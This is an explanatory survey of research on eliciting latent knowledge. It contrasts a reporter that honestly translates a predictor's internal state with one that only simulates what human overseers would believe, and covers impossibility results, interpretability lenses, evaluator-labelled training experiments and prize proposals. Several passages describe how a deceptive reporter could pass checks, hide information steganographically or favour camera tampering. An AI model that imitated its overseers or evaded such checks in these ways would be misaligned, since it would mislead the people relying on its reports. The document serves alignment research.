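Mathematical logic has a more general version of this objection. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns each word in the language to something in a chosen collection of objects. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore work out what people want to hear and then choose a meaning for "diamond" that makes it true. Its reports would all be true under its own interpretation, but they would be useless. Requiring the reporter to translate rather than invent answers doesn't prevent this.

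The theorem sometimes needs an infinite collection of objects, which no network provides, so for networks this is an analogy, not a proof. A developer could also require the same interpretation for every question, which would leave far fewer to choose from. But the developer still couldn't tell from the labels alone whether a remaining interpretation was right.

Stronger evidence has to come from how the network uses its variables. If a pattern of activations represents France, replacing it with the pattern for China should change the capital, main language and continent the model gives. An interpretation that only happened to fit some labels would probably fail several of these tests. A network's training history can also help. If pictures of cats first enter the training data at a known point and a new detector forms soon afterwards, it is more likely to be a detector for cats.

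### How much of a language model people can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. A companion article, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these to mental activity that people can describe, such as planning a shopping trip, rather than the activity that keeps them breathing.

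The Jacobian lens is a method for measuring how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to output. Let h be the activations at that layer and h_final those at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The lens is the matrix J, the average of the derivative ∂h_final/∂h over many positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context. Combining J with the model's own step for turning final activations into words gives a direction in the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" at some point.

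These directions reveal steps that the model never writes down. When the text asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In the France and China test, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, the intended answer came first in 76, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best. Number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere, or because its working representation of a number doesn't match the direction for the number's name. The second would be a small ontology mismatch inside a model trained on human language.

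About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the activations that represent particular concepts and split each into a part built from the word directions and a remainder. The first part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, but it had more influence on what the model said. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, then swapped in a different item before it answered. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part built from word directions, and in 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

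People may still be able to understand the other 90% or more of the variance. Variance doesn't measure how many concepts or how much knowledge the activations contain, since a large change in activations may encode one dull fact and a small change an important one. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into a large set of simpler features, and those outside the word directions mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping. Some of the rest may be ordinary concepts that the lens cannot name because it has one direction per token. For example, "prompt injection" can only appear as two separate tokens. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other, and the researchers could not make sense of some of its readings.

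One experiment shows that the remainder can hold information that people would easily understand. The model continued passages of text whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires tracking the number of characters in a line. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same change altered the answer. So the model was using a count that it put into words only when asked. The study doesn't establish how much of the remainder questions could bring out, or whether some of it can't be translated into human terms.

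Claude was trained on human writing, which encouraged it to form representations that match human words. This lens requires a language output, so it could not be applied to a predictor trained only on camera footage. A reporter would have to supply the words, which it would learn from people's answers.

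## Honest translation and imitation of the overseer

People can only give reliable answers about events they understand, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on those events and hope it stays honest about the rest. Christiano and colleagues start with this plan, using a weak AI to operate the SmartVault so that people can follow what happens from the footage and the list of actions. The AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to give the same answers from the latent state.

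Training a reporter to match people's answers could teach it to translate honestly. The predictor already has to work out what happens in the vault, and translating the result may be the easiest way to match those answers. But a reporter can also match all of them by working out what people would say.

### Two reporters with the same score

A direct translator converts the predictor's latent state into human concepts and reports what people should believe, given everything the predictor represents. A human simulator takes from the latent state only what the overseer would see: the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted later footage. It then reports what a person would conclude from these.

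Christiano and colleagues write out both reporters as short programs for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The same calculation works for the vault. Let P(w) be the probability that the predictor gives to a possible course of events w, and let v(w) be the footage that w would produce. Let d(w) be 1 if the diamond ends up on the pedestal in w, and 0 if it doesn't. Let B(v) be the probability that someone who had watched v would give to the diamond being there. The two answers, each summed over every possible w, are:

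- Direct translator: Σ P(w) · d(w)
- Human simulator: Σ P(w) · B(v(w))

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a theft hidden by a photograph and 0.1 to the diamond staying where it is. The footage shows a diamond either way, and a person who watches it is 97% sure that the diamond is there. When asked for the probability that the diamond is there, the direct translator outputs 0.1, while the human simulator outputs 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.97.

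On most episodes the two reporters give the same answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?":

| Situation | Does the footage mislead people? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in front of a working camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and holds a crude drawing of it up to the lens | No | No | No |
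| A thief takes the diamond and covers the lens with a perfect picture | Yes | No | Yes |
| The diamond is safe, but a camera fault makes the pedestal look empty | Yes | Yes | No |

If the training data contains only episodes like the first three, both reporters get every answer right, so the labels don't determine which of the two the training process produces.

### Why labelling errors favour the simulator

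The direct translator and the human simulator tie only if people label every episode correctly. Suppose people label 1,000 episodes, and in 10 of them a reflection in the glass leads them to label an empty pedestal as holding a diamond. The direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels and matches only 990, while the human simulator matches all 1,000. Training that rewards only agreement with the labels will favor the simulator, because the simulator models how people produced them.

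This happens only if the errors follow a pattern. If people had pressed the wrong button in 10 random episodes, neither reporter could predict which ones, and both would score 990. Friedl and colleagues likewise distinguish systematic mistakes, which a model can learn, from noisy ones.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that an alternative is clearly better, so that an honest answer isn't penalised merely because a person would have put it differently. A second AI could point out how a judgement might be wrong, and people could then leave doubtful cases unlabelled. If the reporter needs only 10,000 labels, an error rate far below 1 in 10,000 will usually leave no errors. Developers could also look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing cases, then recheck or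 drop them. They think that even an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable with enough care, but this is a guess.

They also mention that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, put more weight on such errors and expected them to cause trouble once AI was powerful enough. They themselves treat the errors as secondary because perfect labels would still leave the two reporters tied. And if developers found a training method that produced the direct translator from perfect labels, it would probably still work with a small number of mistakes.

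### A game between a builder and a breaker

To look for a better plan, Christiano and colleagues play a game with two roles:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the people might work.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
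5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter after all. If this succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker has to describe a case where the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and is in a position to know better. The last condition is met if, for instance, the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. A dispute over whether something is still the same diamond doesn't count.

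But the breaker's case doesn't have to be likely. The authors worry that a method which works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also find it quicker to test ideas on simple imaginary cases than to wait for experiments. The drawback is that a strategy can lose this game and still work on most of the systems anyone builds.

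The breaker responds to the plan of training on easy cases with the human simulator. The builder's natural reply is to find better data, from episodes in which the person watching would be wrong but the developers know the truth in some other way.

### Labels from the person who made the plan

A trusted person can produce such data by operating the vault, trying to fool the people watching, and then labelling the episode. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this episode wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

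The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer. If the operator explained the trick, the observer could follow it, so the trick is one that humans can understand. A reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses will find number 9. It misses only the tricks that the predictor failed to recognise, and the direct translator gets those wrong too. The training data therefore gives the direct translator no advantage over this reporter.

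The careful imitator fails when a powerful planner uses something no person knows. In one example, an attack corrupts the computer's memory through an undiscovered physical property of transistors, under conditions that look harmless. The imitator checks its hundred weaknesses and reports that all is well. Even imitating the operator wouldn't help, because a person whose actions set off this effect would almost certainly have done so by accident and would be as surprised as anyone watching.

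### Helping people to understand more

The builder can respond by using AI assistants to teach people more before they operate the vault and label the results. The assistants could help people propose hypotheses, run experiments and learn about things like transistors. Several proposals, including debate and iterated amplification, are meant to keep such assistants trustworthy. Very roughly, they break a task into smaller parts until a person can judge each part directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works and that the assistants report their findings honestly.

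They object that there is no particular reason why gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, and human learning should reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters in whatever direction improves its predictions, whereas people improve their understanding through changes they can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The model that explains could well take far more compute to train.

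The authors want a method that needs only slightly more computation than building the system without it. Otherwise, they fear, someone will leave the method out. Within that limit, a bad reporter can imitate the best-informed people that the available computation could produce, and it will miss any tampering that relies on what those people still don't know. This counterexample wouldn't rule the strategy out if developers were willing to use any amount of computation. The builder could also defeat the counterexample by showing that people can learn anything gradient descent can, using a similar amount of computation, but the authors know of no such argument.

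### Adopting the model that predicts best

If gradient descent learns faster than people do, people could use it to choose what to believe. Imitative generalisation is a speculative way to do this by searching for a better human Bayes net. It trains a model to predict how well people, with AI help, would forecast after each possible change to their Bayes net, then picks the change with the best predicted result. People adopt that change, operate the vault with their new understanding, and label what happens. A reporter that imitates people whose understanding comes from ordinary science would get some of these labels wrong.

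The breaker replies with ontology mismatch, because the model that predicts best may have no variable for a diamond. The model could also keep the word "diamond" but attach it to something else, and if nobody noticed, people would confidently label the wrong thing.

In each round, the builder found better-informed people to write the labels, and the breaker found a reporter that imitated those people. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data isn't enough and that developers also need a way to make training select the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. They explore regularisers, which penalise a reporter based on how it computes its answers.

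### The weather reporter

The counterexamples show that particular proposals fail, while Friedl and colleagues prove a result that covers many training methods. They use causal influence diagrams (CIDs), which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and for utilities, which measure how well the agent did. The other variables are called chance variables. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before it decides.

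Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and a report that gives the temperature (M₁), rainfall (M₂) and wind speed (M₃). Its answer is the decision D, and its training reward is the utility U. If the question is about temperature, the developers can compare the answer with M₁ and set U to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The diagram also contains a variable Y for sunshine, which affects the measurements but isn't included in the reports. A variable is observable for the agent if it has an arrow into D, and latent otherwise. Y has no arrow into D, so it is latent for the agent. The developers see the same reports, so Y is latent for them too, and they can't base a reward directly on it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from Y to U.

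A distributional shift changes the probability distributions of some variables. For example, temperatures might average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C in training, but 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C in reports from hotter countries. A policy maps every combination of report and question to an answer, or to a probability for each possible answer. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from shifts to policies, so the definition includes how a system would behave in circumstances it never encountered in training.

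An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected utility. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", the agent learns of this, and another station's readings determine its reward. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and instead estimates the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is.

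### Saying what is true and saying what one believes

A natural idea is to reward true answers and hope that the agent becomes honest. Friedl and colleagues define the two separately. The answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. With P_A for the probabilities in that model, an honest answer y satisfies, for every other value y′:

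P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations)

If the weather reporter's model gives sun a higher probability than cloud, "sunny" is the honest answer even if the day turns out cloudy.

The paper describes two football referees who are honest and wrong. The first lacks information. He trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so he occasionally repeats their error. The second has a bad model of his situation. His linesmen are perfect, but he believes they have been bribed and overrules a correct call.

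With enough information and a good enough model, the difference between honesty and truthfulness disappears. Friedl and colleagues build on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that behaves almost optimally under every shift must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. If the agent's observations also determine the answer, its best guess will be the truth, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding truth would then reward honesty, as long as the people giving the reward knew the truth.

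### The theorem

When they don't, the reward has to come from an evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues add a variable E for this guess and set U to 1 when the agent's answer matches it. They call an agent that always gives this guess an evaluation simulator, a more general term than "human simulator" because the evaluator may be a machine.

They first prove a strict form of the point about labelling errors. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict sometimes differs from the most likely truth. If the evaluator makes such mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An honest agent would give up reward, so it wouldn't be optimal.

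The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under another shift. It assumes the training strategy is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these conditions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

We can add a few details to the weather example to show how the proof works. Suppose that in all the training reports it was sunny whenever the temperature was above 15°C and cloudy otherwise. The developers judge sunshine by the thermometer, so they are always right in training. In a hotter country, many cloudy days are also above 15°C. Rain shows that these days are cloudy, but the developers still go by the thermometer.

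1. Define two goals. Under U, an answer earns 1 if it names the most likely weather given the report. Under Ũ, it earns 1 if it matches the developers' verdict.
2. In training, the verdict is always right, so the same policies are optimal for both goals.
3. In the hotter country, the most likely weather on a wet day at 22°C is cloud, but the developers' verdict is sun. The answer "sunny" earns 1 under Ũ and 0 under U.
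4. Take an agent whose policy is optimal for Ũ under every shift. By step 2, it is also optimal for U throughout training, so it counts as robustly capable there.
5. An indifferent training strategy may produce this agent, which answers "sunny" in the hotter country.

The agent is just as skilled in the hotter country, but it pursues the wrong goal there, which the paper calls goal misgeneralisation. The paper proves the general version as a lemma, which applies to any training that fits two goals equally well.

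The proof assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The agent can therefore imitate the evaluator even when there is nothing to translate. The result doesn't depend on the system having aims in the wider world, and the paper extends it to non-agentic designs such as the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would only explain and predict.

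The paper's abstract states the result for all feedback that depends only on behaviour. The formal theorem also requires the indifference condition, under which any robustly capable agent is a possible result of training. Given that condition, the proof only has to show that an evaluation simulator is a robustly capable agent. The theorem doesn't establish that any actual training method meets the condition.

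### What remains possible

An honest agent and the evaluation simulator both pass the same training, and the theorem does not estimate which is more likely to result. Friedl and colleagues rule out certainty that a method will produce an honest agent, but a method could still do so nearly every time.

Adding data can make things worse. If the developers include the hotter country's reports but still judge by the thermometer, their mistakes are in the training data and follow a pattern. The result on learnable mistakes implies that every robustly capable agent will then imitate those mistakes. The developers also have to judge more accurately, for instance by putting a sunshine recorder at every station. The recorders remove the problem for sunshine, but the theorem stops applying altogether only if the evaluator is right about every question under every shift.

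Economists have ways to get honest reports from people with private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why this doesn't solve the problem of getting honest answers from a reporter. The auction works because the winner receives the object, but a deployed reporter may receive no reward for its answers, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

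A training method could also examine the agent's internals. Two agents that behave the same may compute their answers differently, and a method that detects the difference can treat them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback, and Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary.

A reporter's internals can also mislead developers. A human simulator contains a model of people, so developers might try to detect it by testing whether access to the reporter makes people's answers easier to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on outside proposals, describes an "obfuscated human-simulator" that defeats such tests. Its model of people is so scrambled that unscrambling it could be much harder than learning to predict people from scratch. Access to the reporter then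 doesn't help with prediction, and developers can't use the test to distinguish the simulator from a direct translator.

Finally, training may in practice favour either honest translation or imitation of the overseer over the other. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, review evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. They also cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors but copied others. Developers who knew that such tendencies favoured honest answers would have a reason to expect an honest agent, but the copied errors show that the tendencies don't always help.

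### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

Harris and colleagues try to influence this generalisation by telling the model who is judging it. A label in each training prompt describes the evaluator that gave the feedback, including that evaluator's faults. After training, the developers use a label that describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model has learned to adapt its answers to the evaluator described, and will do the same for this new one. Part of their motivation is the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator.

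In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on deliberately slanted political writing. The training set had 3,150 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for opposite sides of the same issue. The sample answers followed one of four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and argued better for the side that the profile favoured. One version of the model was trained with the correct profile as a label, another with randomly shuffled labels, and a third with no labels. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs, giving the two models trained with labels the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training.

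With correct labels, the model treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones, so the extra words in the prompt don't explain the gain. But the original model, given the same instruction and no slanted training, scored 82.0%, which means the labels recovered 15.0 of the 32.2 percentage points lost in training. The model may have learned to link the slant to the labels, and so shown less of it without them, rather than formed any general idea of a better evaluator. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers, and the researchers treat the scores as showing only the direction of the effect.

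The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. Leaving aside a bonus for varied output, the reward depended on the suggestibility s:

| User's answer | Reward if the model accepts it | Reward if the model rejects it |
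|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Accepting a wrong answer earned more reward than rejecting it when s was above 1, and less when s was below 1. Because s averaged 1, a model without labels earned as much reward on average by accepting everything as by checking the sums.

After training, the researchers set the label to 0% suggestibility, lower than any value the model had seen. The model then wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8% with correct ones. These figures are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and stayed about as sycophantic as the original model in the other three.

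The results don't contradict the theorem, because the label is one more observable variable and a new label falls outside the training set. A model that gives the answers the described evaluator would want and a model that has only learned to please the evaluators it met in training agree on every training label, so the feedback still can't guarantee which of the two training will produce. Harris and colleagues discuss a related worry that a model may discount a label describing an evaluator it doesn't believe exists. They argue that the model will probably take the label seriously to some extent, because it is otherwise uncertain how people will judge it, but they remain unsure. They also expect descriptions of evaluators to contain errors, though they think it is easier to describe one's feedback accurately than to give accurate feedback.

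The experiments give some evidence about likelihood, because the label changed behaviour beyond the range used in training. In the addition task, however, the extrapolation was short, because about half of the training labels were already paired with a reward that favoured honest rejection. The three failed runs never learned to use the label, so they aren't examples of the theorem's ambiguity.

Neither task involved latent knowledge. The program that calculated the reward for the sums had every correct answer, and anyone could have checked them. In the SmartVault, the new label would have to describe an evaluator who sees behind the photograph. Given this label, a reporter might translate what the predictor represents, or it might simulate a person with more cameras, who would still miss the attack through the transistors.

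## Choosing a reporter by how it computes its answer

Better training data never ruled out the human simulator, and the impossibility theorem applies to feedback that depends only on behaviour. Christiano and colleagues therefore turned to regularisers, which can distinguish between two reporters even when they give the same answers.

With a regulariser, training minimises

question-answering loss + λ × penalty

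where the loss measures disagreement with people's labels and λ sets how much the penalty counts. When the direct translator and the human simulator tie on the loss, training favours whichever has the lower penalty. The authors tried five penalties and found a counterexample to each.

### Shorter and faster programs

A human simulator needs the whole human Bayes net, an inference method, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. A direct translator only needs functions that find human concepts in the latent state. Developers could therefore penalise complexity, for example with weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero. They could also train a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator that only reports the location of diamonds needs very few concepts, while a simulator still needs most of the human model to answer that one question well.

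This penalty fails when the predictor is large. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, but the translator's grows with the difference between the predictor's model and the human's. If the question is how many people are in the room and the predictor reasons in low-level physics, the translator may have to identify atoms from fields, then molecules, rigid objects and finally people.

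Suppose, with invented numbers, that imitation has a fixed complexity of 1,000 units, while translation has a complexity of 200 units plus 100 for each layer of abstraction. With four layers, translation's complexity is 600, so the penalty favors it. With eight layers the two are equal, and with nine, translation reaches 1,100 and the penalty favors imitation. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both complexities by the same factor. Christiano and colleagues accepted that the number of layers of physics can't grow forever, but they thought translation might already be complex for the networks of 2021.

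A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even a simple question, while the translator may only have to look up something the predictor has already computed. A very large predictor is again a problem, because if it has 10^13 variables, almost any answer may require reading a great many of them. But the simulator's computation time isn't fixed either, because inference can be arbitrarily hard, and the translator can reuse more of the predictor's work as the predictor grows.

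The time penalty works only if the training questions require hard inference. Decrypting a message without the key is an extreme case that is infeasible for people and probably for the predictor too, so it would defeat both reporters. Developers would need cases that the predictor solves, that a simulator can solve only slowly, and that people can still label with confidence. The authors don't know whether such a dataset exists, but they were more hopeful after this counterexample than after the earlier ones.

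### The robber who steals only if unseen

The predictor computes the later footage last, after computing the events that produce it, so a reporter that relies on that footage is suspicious. Developers could let the reporter read any of the predictor's activations, but penalise it for all the computation needed to produce the ones it reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the earliest inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

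Suppose a robber takes the diamond, puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves, and the screen later tears. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen tears, because that determines what people will believe.

Now suppose a more careful robber, who will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor works through the plan in this order:

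1. The robber tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and leaves no clue.
2. It follows that people will believe the diamond is safe.
3. The robber does or doesn't take the diamond.

A bad reporter can search for any argument that the diamond will be there or that people will think it is, and answer "Yes" as soon as it finds one. It answers after step 2, while the direct translator has to wait for step 3. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favours it. A planner scored by such a reporter would gain from arranging the tampering in step 1.

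### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator relies on what the variables mean in one particular predictor. For example, it might test whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, which would give nonsense with a predictor where those variables meant something else. A human simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it works with every predictor that represents them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it gives answers that people find plausible.

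A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects. The reporter imitates people if the actual predictor matches the description, and gives nonsense otherwise. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, so its penalty is log 1 = 0, the lowest possible. Checking for a match takes little extra computation.

Storing the description takes parameters, so developers could add a complexity penalty. But a huge predictor can have a short description, as when a model of physics applies the same few laws to every atom. Checking for such a predictor then adds little complexity, while translating from it may still be long and slow. The authors saw more promise when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which they considered the typical case.

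### Answers that have to agree with each other

The last of the five penalties compares answers across episodes. Two episodes might have almost the same actions and footage, except that the edge of a fake picture shows in one. A human simulator reports tampering only in that one, and people who compare the answers may find this suspicious. A reporter that can't predict which episodes people will compare would have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of combinations, and answering honestly might take the least computation. Contrast-consistent search, which researchers have tried on language models, relies on a much simpler check, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

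The counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers would pass the checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that false but consistent answers always exist, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people also choose between consistent stories by preferring simple patterns that have held before. The difficulty of finding such answers depends mostly on the human model, so the computation required may not grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still give honest translation a large advantage.

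Combining penalties reduced the range of cases in which training favored the simulator. By the end of 2021, the authors were unsure whether any fundamental difficulty remained, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as it overcame the counterexamples ARC had already listed. Many entrants arrived at the same ideas, most of which ARC had also considered.

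One group of proposals rewarded reporters for being sensitive to what happens in the world. This should favour the direct translator, whose answers can differ even when the footage is the same. But a reporter can also vary its answers in this way by using the latent state as a random seed, the number from which a program generates apparently random choices. If people who saw the footage would be 97% sure that the diamond was there, this reporter answers "Yes" for 97% of the latent states that fit the footage and "No" for the other 3%. The answer it gives for a state doesn't depend on whether anyone took the diamond.

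Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. A robber might raise a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost alike, but the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty works only if similar events have similar latent states. A predictor that stored its beliefs as sentences could represent the opposite situation by adding "not", and an honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly too.

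Other entrants tried to limit what the reporter could read. If the reporter always reads the same few activations, it fails on a predictor that stores facts wherever there is room. If it can choose where to read, the careful robber defeats it again. Some entrants proposed compressing the latent state so that the reporter could still answer questions but nobody could reconstruct the footage. But the compressor could run a human simulator and keep only the simulator's conclusions. ARC wasn't sure that this was computationally feasible, and thought the proposal made a bad reporter's task harder.

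Abram Demski proposed a cause-and-effect test in which developers make the smallest change to the latent state that switches the reporter's answer to "the diamond is gone", rerun the rest of the predictor, and check whether the other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could pass by treating changes to one small part of the latent state as coded instructions. A particular change there would make it answer like someone who has been told that the diamond is gone. That would then be the smallest change that switches the answer, and the other answers would be consistent with it.

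A more gradual approach is to train a series of slightly stronger predictors and update the reporter a little for each. Machine-learning researchers commonly hope that a system that starts out honest will stay honest, because staying honest needs only small changes. This becomes difficult when a predictor starts to predict in a different way. In the Game of Life, it might go from tracking single cells to tracking gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. An honest reporter would then need a whole new set of translations for gliders, and imitating people may be a smaller change. The reporter could end up translating what the predictor represents in one of these ways and imitating people about the rest.

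Some entries resembled the evaluator labels that Harris and colleagues later tested. These entries proposed training a model on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers, each tagged with a number n, and then asking for the judgement at a much higher n. ARC objected that the simplest model might learn how the labels were produced at each n. If no real overseer could have produced the higher n, the model might treat it as an accident, and its answer might not be true.

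### Making the predictor depend on the answers

All these methods train a reporter for a predictor that doesn't need it. A question-and-answer bottleneck, one of the prize-winning designs, makes prediction depend on the answers by splitting the predictor in two. The first part receives the early footage and the planned actions, predicts what will happen, and answers questions about it. The second part has to forecast the later footage by asking the first part questions. A human simulator's answers would leave out whatever people fail to understand, making the forecasts less accurate. Predicting well would therefore require the first part to translate what it represents into human terms.

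The design has trouble when the first part represents more than people can express. In the attack through an undiscovered property of transistors, for example, an honest answer can't convey the property if no human term describes it. Either the forecast gets worse, or training produces a hidden way to pass the information on.

Steganography, or hiding information in ordinary-looking text, needs very little room. Twenty yes-or-no questions whose answers people can't check could carry any of about a million (2^20) messages. The second part could also use questions to recover the original input, then redo the prediction itself. Developers could penalise long or unusual answers and require the answers to be consistent. But as ARC points out, a consistent story still leaves details open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and each of these can carry a message. People could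 exclude questions about the moon, but a plan that may involve tampering also leaves many relevant facts open.

A model with a strict bottleneck might still predict adequately if a short summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, were enough. The developers would then have an honest reporter but a weaker predictor.

Thinking via a human imitator is a design meant to avoid this drawback. It assumes that developers have a perfect simulation of the person who labels the data, including that person's Bayes net, and it keeps the simulation fixed. If the system has 90 steps to forecast the footage, the predictor might use the first 30. An encoder then writes the predictor's conclusions into the simulated person's beliefs, the simulated person reasons for 30 steps, and a decoder passes the results back to the predictor for the last 30. At the end, the encoder writes the predictor's conclusions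 into the simulated person again, and the reporter reads the answer from there.

An encoder would waste a third of the time available for prediction if it gave the simulated person only the beliefs a viewer would have. To stop the encoder from being honest during the prediction and dishonest at the end, developers would randomize the timing so that it can't detect whether a question comes next. After training, the predictor can use all 90 steps itself, so knowledge that people can't express doesn't have to pass through the simulated person. This is an advantage over the bottleneck.

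But the predictor may have more useful ways to use the simulated person than honest translation. The encoder could show them footage from extra, imaginary cameras. This footage would be accurate in training, but a cleverer plan could fool the imaginary cameras too, and the person would still believe the diamond was in the vault. Alignment Research Center gives a stranger example, in which the encoder describes a room with a computer in the corner running a calculation that the predictor needs. If everything in the described scene depends on the result, the simulated person spends their time working it out. The predictor then gets useful work from someone whose beliefs have almost nothing to do with the vault.

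### Is the diamond on camera for the normal reason?

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes detecting tampering without translating the latent state. Developers start with episodes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's weights and inputs lead it to forecast a diamond in these episodes. For a new plan, they ask whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the same reason.

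In a predictor that simulates physics, the normal reason might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does, so π no longer applies. π fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom, because the atoms normally stay in place when disturbances are too small to move them, whereas here somebody arranged for a huge disturbance to leave no trace.

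Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as the probability that the diamond appears safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted episodes. For a new input x*, the method estimates how much of f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons account for. If the average is 0.90 and a new plan scores 0.99, the normal reasons might account for nearly all of the extra 0.09, for example because this plan locks the door earlier. If they account for almost none of it, some other mechanism produced most of the increase.

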